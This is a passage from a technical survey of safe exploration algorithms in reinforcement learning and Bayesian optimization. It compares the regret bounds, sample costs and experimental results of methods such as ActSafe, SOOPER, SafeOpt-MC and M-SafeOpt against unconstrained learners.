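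ActSafe has two stages, like StageOpt. In the first, the agent ignores the task's reward and picks the certified policy whose predicted path goes through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the policy with the highest task reward among those that pass the same safety test. Methods that skip the first stage can get stuck with a poor policy, much as Safe-UCB got stuck with poor settings.

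Safety has a weaker meaning here than in SafeOpt. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode, where each collision might cost 1, is at most a budget d. A safe policy can therefore still collide or exceed the budget in a single episode. The theory assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, the noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with a bounded RKHS norm.

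A new policy π enters the certified set if some certified policy π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model and D measures how much the cost could change if the agent switched to π. When the two policies differ by a small amount a in every action, D is

D = T · (L_c a + T C L_f a/σ)

for an episode of T steps. L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, C is the highest possible cost per step, and σ is here the noise level of the dynamics. The second term is usually much larger, because one different action can change every state that follows.

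This certificate allows only tiny steps. With T = 100, both Lipschitz constants and C equal to 1, and σ = 0.1, even a policy 25 units under its budget certifies only policies whose actions differ from its own by at most 0.00025. If the episode is twice as long, the permitted difference falls to about a quarter of that. More data can lower P(π′) but don't change D. The theorem guarantees that the agent finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes, but an agent that followed this rule literally would need very many episodes.

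The practical version scales to larger problems by combining ActSafe with Dreamer, which learns a model of the environment from images. Tests by As and colleagues covered two standard collections of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and RWRL, including tasks where the agent sees only camera images. The researchers report strong results on tasks that are hard to explore and significantly fewer constraint violations than with other methods. These results suggest that separate expansion is still useful with large neural networks, but they don't test the formal guarantee, which applies to the idealized algorithm.

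A fixed switch between stages is hard to time because switching too early may leave the best policy uncertified, while switching too late wastes episodes on parts of the world that don't matter for the task. In SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent instead maximizes a single reward throughout the run, which adds bonuses for exploration and expansion to the task reward. This lets it weigh a detour to the boundary against progress on the task at any point. When continuing might exceed the safety budget, the agent falls back on a cautious policy learned from earlier data or in a simulator. The method was tested on standard simulated tasks and a real robot. It depends on the cautious policy being safe and on bonuses large enough to make the agent expand without distracting it from the task.

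### When full expansion is still the better choice

Full expansion makes sense when safety is much easier to measure than performance. Sui and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which doctors at first ask patients only whether a stimulus is comfortable. Once the doctors have mapped the comfortable range, they can measure how well the treatment works only within that range. A goal-directed method needs performance data from the start to determine which part of the boundary matters.

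StageOpt is also easier to use when performance and safety have different scales, because it never weighs one against the other. It is easier, too, when the only feedback on performance is which of two options a patient prefers.

A narrow focus can also miss an optimum that is hard to reach, because an agent that concentrates on the most promising settings may neglect the unpromising ones it has to certify on the way there. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, the greedier version of ITL was faster on the island, where expansion was easy, but the version that weighted all potential optima equally was faster on the tasks where expansion was harder.

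How the agent will be used later also matters. A rover that has to make one delivery needs only one safe path, so GoOSE's 70% reduction in measurements is a real gain. A rover that will receive a new destination every day can eventually use most of the map. Exploring it all at the start may then require few extra measurements, and the rover can plan later trips without stopping to certify new ground.

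## How much slower than unconstrained exploration

A cautious learner has to use trials to certify that a setting is safe before trying it, whereas an unconstrained learner can try any setting in its first trial. In theory, the cautious learner can be anywhere from barely slower to a hundred or more times slower, depending on the task and on how "safe" is defined.

### Two bounds with the same constant

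The usual unconstrained algorithm for comparison is GP-UCB, which always tries the setting with the highest upper bound on performance. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, judge it by its regret. The regret of one trial is the best possible value minus the value at the setting tried, and the cumulative regret R_T is the sum over the first T trials. They prove that, with high probability,

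R_T ≤ √(C₁ T β² γ), where C₁ = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²)

Here β is the confidence multiplier, γ the information capacity and s the noise level. Dividing by T gives the average regret, and the best trial is at least as good as the average. GP-UCB has therefore tried a setting within ε of the best value once

T ≥ C₁ β² γ / ε²

For SafeOpt-MC, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the agent knows a setting within ε of the best reachable value once

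n ≥ C₁ β² γ (N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of settings that the agent could certify from its seed if it knew the constraints exactly. The constant C₁ is the same in both formulas, and the safe bound has the extra factor N + 1.

With s = 0.1, C₁ is about 1.73. If ε = 0.1, β = 2.5 and γ = 10, GP-UCB needs at most about 11,000 trials. With 100 reachable settings, the bound for SafeOpt-MC is 101 times as high, or about 1.1 million trials.

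Both numbers are upper bounds on the trials an algorithm needs. The difference between them may come from the proofs, so it doesn't show that a cautious agent is 101 times slower, or slower at all. Both bounds are also far above what experiments need. The first quadrotor agent found good gains in 30 flights.

The calculation also simplifies by holding γ at 10 for both algorithms, although γ grows with the number of measurements. Measuring a single setting 1.1 million times would give a γ of about 9.3, so a run of that length over 100 settings would have a higher γ and a higher bound. A second simplification is using the same β for both. Srinivas and colleagues' formula above applies to a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process, whereas SafeOpt-MC's guarantee applies to fixed functions with a bounded norm. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*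 (2020), GP-UCB's regret grows like √(γT) in the random case and like γ√T in the fixed case, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Where the extra factor comes from

In our example, the proven bound for safe exploration includes about 11,000 trials for each stage in which the certified set stays the same. The set can grow at most N times, so there are at most N + 1 stages, each counted at the full 11,000 trials. In practice, the agent keeps its old data, so it doesn't start from scratch whenever the set grows.

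For a small domain, counting measurements gives a much smaller upper bound. With the numbers above and a prior standard deviation of 1, 25 measurements at one setting narrow its interval to 0.1. The agent always measures the candidate with the widest interval, so it won't measure that setting again while another candidate's interval is wider than 0.1. With 100 reachable settings, it finishes after at most 2,500 measurements, regardless of the number of stages.

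The same count applies to GP-UCB on a domain of 100 settings. If it returns to a setting it has already measured 25 times, the regret there is at most 0.1. So the factor of 101 disappears in this example, as long as β stays at 2.5 for both.

Some delay is unavoidable, though. Suppose that the agent relies on the Lipschitz rule and measures one certified setting to find out whether it may enter the next. The safety margin has to be at least L times the distance between them, and the true margin exceeds this by a small surplus. The agent must rule out that the margin is slightly too small, because the next setting could then be unsafe. If it accepts a 5% risk of error, even the best test with a fixed number of measurements needs about

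(1.64 · s / surplus)²

of them for an even chance of passing. At a noise level of 0.1, that is about 3 measurements for a surplus of 0.1 and about 270 for a surplus of 0.01. An unconstrained learner can skip this test and try the next setting immediately. The price is therefore highest where the agent can only just certify its next step.

### Whether the constraint binds at the optimum

A simpler problem shows more clearly when safety is expensive. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses a vector x and suffers a loss of μᵀx plus noise. The vector μ is unknown. In every round, the choice must satisfy

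μᵀBx ≤ c

with high probability, where the agent knows the matrix B and the limit c. It observes only the loss and never the value of the constraint.

Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with random choices from a small set that is safe for every possible μ. It uses the results to estimate μ and certify a larger set, then picks the certified choice that could have the lowest loss. The best choice, x*, may still lie outside the certified set, whereas it would always be available without a constraint. They call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

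The size of this loss depends on the safety gap, Δ = c − μᵀBx*, which measures how far the best safe choice is from the limit. If Δ is positive and the agent knows it, a short first phase is enough to certify x*. The length of this phase is proportional to 1/Δ² and grows only logarithmically with the total number of rounds T. The agent then learns as fast as an unconstrained one, and its regret grows like √T. Lower bounds show that even an unconstrained agent can't improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

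If Δ is zero, x* lies exactly on the limit and the certified set always stops short of it. A first phase of T′ rounds costs regret in proportion to T′. It leaves an error in the certified set of about 1/√T′, which the agent pays for in every later round. The total is roughly

T′ + T/√T′

which is smallest when T′ is proportional to T^(2/3). The regret then grows like T^(2/3) too. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent needs 10,000 rounds to bring its average regret down to 0.01 in the first case and a million in the second.

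Amani and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could do better when Δ is zero, so this difference is again between upper bounds. An agent that doesn't know Δ has to plan for the worst case or estimate Δ as it learns. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates Δ, and in a simulation it reduces regret when Δ is positive, but they don't analyse its regret separately. In another simulated case, skipping the first phase made regret much worse, so exploring too little at the start can also increase regret.

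Constraints often bind in robotics because engineers want machines to move as fast as safety allows. In the circular quadrotor flights, the limit on tracking error stopped the agent from raising the speed. The linear problem is still easy because its safe set is convex and so has no gaps. Its T^(2/3) rate therefore describes only the loss from approaching a boundary and leaves out any loss from missing a separate region.

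### When safety depends on a single dial

Raising the dose of a drug usually raises its toxicity. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, show how much an agent gains from knowing this. The agent chooses a dose z between 0 and 1 together with other settings x, such as the dose of a second drug. The probability that the toxicity g(z, x) stays at or below a limit in every trial must be high. Toxicity rises with z, and a dose of zero is safe for every x.

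For each x, the safe doses then form an unbroken range that starts at zero, so the agent can reach every safe combination by starting there and raising the dose. Losalka and Scarlett can therefore measure regret against the best safe setting overall instead of the best reachable one.

Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, discards any x that can no longer be optimal. It considers raising the dose only where a higher dose could beat the best result so far. Its regret grows at most like

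(1 + L_f/L′_g) · (β_g √(T γ_g) + β_f √(T γ_f))

where the subscripts f and g stand for performance and toxicity. Both terms in the second bracket have the same form as GP-UCB's bound. The constant L_f limits how fast performance can rise with the dose, and L′_g is the lowest rate at which toxicity rises.

The slowdown from safety here depends on the ratio of the two constants, L_f/L′_g. If the agent knows the toxicity at its highest certified dose to within w, the true limit is at most w/L′_g higher, and performance there is better by at most L_f·w/L′_g. With L_f = 1 and L′_g = 0.5, the first bracket equals 3. If toxicity rises at a rate of only 0.01, the bracket equals 101, because a small error in toxicity then leaves a wide range of safe doses uncertified. Losalka and Scarlett argue that limits of this kind are unavoidable in general.

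This result depends heavily on the seed as well as on monotonicity. Because a dose of zero is safe for every x, the algorithm has a seed in every part of the domain, which a SafeOpt user rarely has. The algorithm also works with an ordinary seed, but the guarantee would then apply only to the reachable settings. Losalka and Scarlett's earlier paper, *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), treats the simpler case in which one function is both goal and constraint. It proves that the agent identifies approximately the entire safe region. In tests on three functions, the agent found the boundary almost exactly without trying an unsafe point.

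The 2024 experiments compare M-SafeOpt with SafeOpt-MC on a simulated trial of two drugs and on a test function with three local optima. M-SafeOpt's average regret kept falling, and it tried no unsafe settings. SafeOpt-MC did not achieve sublinear regret, because it kept measuring poor settings near the boundary. But it did well when Losalka and Scarlett counted only the best dose it had found for each x. That final result matters most to an engineer who tunes a robot once, while cumulative regret is the relevant measure in a drug trial, where every poor dose goes to a patient. The experiments did not include an unconstrained learner, so they don't show how much the safety constraint slows exploration.

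### Average limits are cheaper to satisfy

In theory, a safety limit barely slows exploration in one setting. Huang, Yang and Liang (2023) study reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent first explores without any goal and later has to plan for whatever goal it receives. They assume the agent already knows a safe baseline policy. With high probability, their algorithms stay within the safety limit throughout exploration, and the number of episodes they need matches the best known results without a safety limit, up to constant factors.

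However, the limit applies to a policy's expected cost per episode. Suppose the budget is 1, the baseline policy costs 0.5 on average and a reckless exploration policy costs 5. An agent that picks the reckless policy at random in one episode out of nine has an expected cost of 1, so it stays within the limit even though the reckless episodes cost five times the budget. SafeOpt's constraint would rule this out because every trial has to meet it. A small slowdown under an average limit is therefore weak evidence of how much slower exploration would be if it had to avoid every crash.

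SOOPER, the method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also limits the expected cost per episode. Its paper proves that the cumulative regret over N episodes grows at most like

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is an information capacity for roughly N log N measurements. This regret is relative to the best policy that satisfies the true constraint, even if that policy was not certified at the start. ActSafe's guarantee, by comparison, covers only the final policy and allows arbitrarily poor performance along the way. The theorem assumes that the best safe policy stays strictly within its budget, although it may come arbitrarily close.

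The power of 7/2 makes the bound weak for rough functions. For the Matérn kernel from the quadrotor experiments, the known upper bound on Γ grows like N^(1/4) even with a single input, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret bound then grows faster than N, so it guarantees nothing. GP-UCB's fixed-function bound, γ√T, remains useful for this kernel with one or two inputs. With the much smoother squared exponential kernel, Γ grows only like a power of log N, and both bounds imply that the average regret goes to zero. The two bounds apply to different problems, so their ratio doesn't measure how much the safety constraint slows exploration.

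### Which optimum to compare with

A cautious agent can have zero regret and still perform badly when regret is measured against the best value in the safely reachable set, as it is for SafeOpt-MC.

The earlier example has the constraint 1 − |x|, with tolerance and grid spacing both 0.1. If performance equals x, the best safe value is 1.0. The table shows the regret over 100 trials for an agent that always tries its best reachable setting.

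| L | Best reachable value | Regret against the reachable optimum | Regret against the true safe optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The agent with L = 10 never leaves its seed, yet it does as well as the others on the first measure. It even has an advantage during learning, because it has nothing to find. Reporting only this regret would therefore favour the most cautious settings.

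The regret of one trial against the true safe optimum has two parts:

(true safe optimum − reachable optimum) + (reachable optimum − value of the trial)

The second part comes from learning, and it shrinks as the agent collects data. The first part comes from the stall, and more data can't reduce it unless someone changes L, the tolerance, the grid, the seed or the method. If a separate safe region contains the optimum, an agent that uses the Lipschitz rule incurs the first part in every trial, so its regret grows in proportion to T, whatever its convergence theorem guarantees about the reachable set.

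A third benchmark is the best value over all parameters, safe or unsafe. It is unfair to the cautious agent because it counts performance that nobody would accept. If a quadrotor flies fastest with gains that sometimes make it crash, the constraint is meant to rule out those gains, so the lost speed shouldn't count as a failure to explore.

In a simulation, researchers can find the true safe optimum by grid search and report both parts of the regret, as was possible for the simulated robot arm in the GoSafeOpt experiments. On a real machine, where they usually can't do this, they can still start the agent from several seeds or use a smaller tolerance and see whether the final performance changes. If it does, at least some runs didn't reach the true safe optimum.

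### Safe and unconstrained learners on the same task

A good measurement of how much caution slows learning would report how many trials each learner needs to reach a given performance, how well it performs in the end and how often it fails. The Furuta pendulum experiment with GoSafe comes close. GoSafe's first two stages alone took 120 trials, while the two runs of expected improvement with constraints, which allows failures, took 28 and 18 in total. GoSafe therefore needed at least four to seven times as many trials, though part of the difference comes from the other method's longer lengthscale.

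Cautious exploration can also end with a worse result than unconstrained exploration, as it did on Bottero and colleagues' random functions but not on the simulated robot arm with four parameters. The penalty for caution therefore varies a lot even among small tuning problems.

SOOPER's 2026 experiments cover larger tasks but don't include a fully unconstrained learner. They compare SOOPER with SAILR, another safe exploration method, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard algorithms that take the cost limit into account but don't guarantee that the agent meets it during learning. On each of five simulated tasks, all four methods started from the same cautious policy, which had trained under different dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. On each one, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit.

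That comparison leaves out any method that broke the limit and performed better, so it can't show how much safety reduces performance. In a more informative test, the agent had to steer a simulated robot to a goal, starting from a policy trained on two million recorded steps. SOOPER stayed within the limit and ended up performing better than all three alternatives, including the two without a guarantee. So a safety guarantee doesn't always mean a worse result, but a better algorithm could also explain SOOPER's advantage.

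Varying the caution within one algorithm avoids this problem. The researchers changed the weight that SOOPER gives to its uncertainty when it predicts costs, on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. Lower weights gave better performance, but higher weights met the limit more reliably and reduced performance only a little. This comparison shows fairly directly how much caution reduces performance, although only for one simulated task and a limit on average cost.

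The starting policy can matter more than the constraint. In another test, halving the size of the goal made it harder to find. Agents that learned their policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. SOOPER did much better when it started from a policy trained on the larger goal. It also learned faster than SAILR, which started from the same policy but braked whenever it detected danger. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy over five runs without exceeding the limit. But an unconstrained learner could start from the same policies, so this head start is not a benefit of safety.

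### What a failure costs

Counting trials alone favours the unconstrained learner, because it treats a crash like any other trial. Suppose that a failure costs as much as k extra trials, for example because someone has to repair the machine. If the cautious learner needs n₁ trials and the other needs n₂ trials with F failures, their total costs are equal when

k = (n₁ − n₂)/F

For the pendulum, using GoSafe's 120 trials as a minimum, k is about 9 in the first run, where the unconstrained method failed 10 times, and 15 in the second, where it failed 7 times. If resetting a fallen pole takes as long as two trials, the unconstrained method is clearly faster overall. If a fall breaks the motor and the repair takes a day, GoSafe is faster overall, even though it needs several times as many trials.

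Sometimes the first failure ends the run, and the unconstrained learner then learns nothing more. Its failure rates on the pendulum were 36% and 39%. If those rates were constant, the first failure would come after about three trials on average, long before the 18 or 28 trials the learner needed. Even at the lower average of 1.6 violations per 50 trials in Hübotter and colleagues' quadcopter task, only about one run in five would get through 50 trials without a violation, if violations occur independently.

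An agent can also lose its ability to learn even if nothing breaks, as Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover did when it got stuck in a crater.
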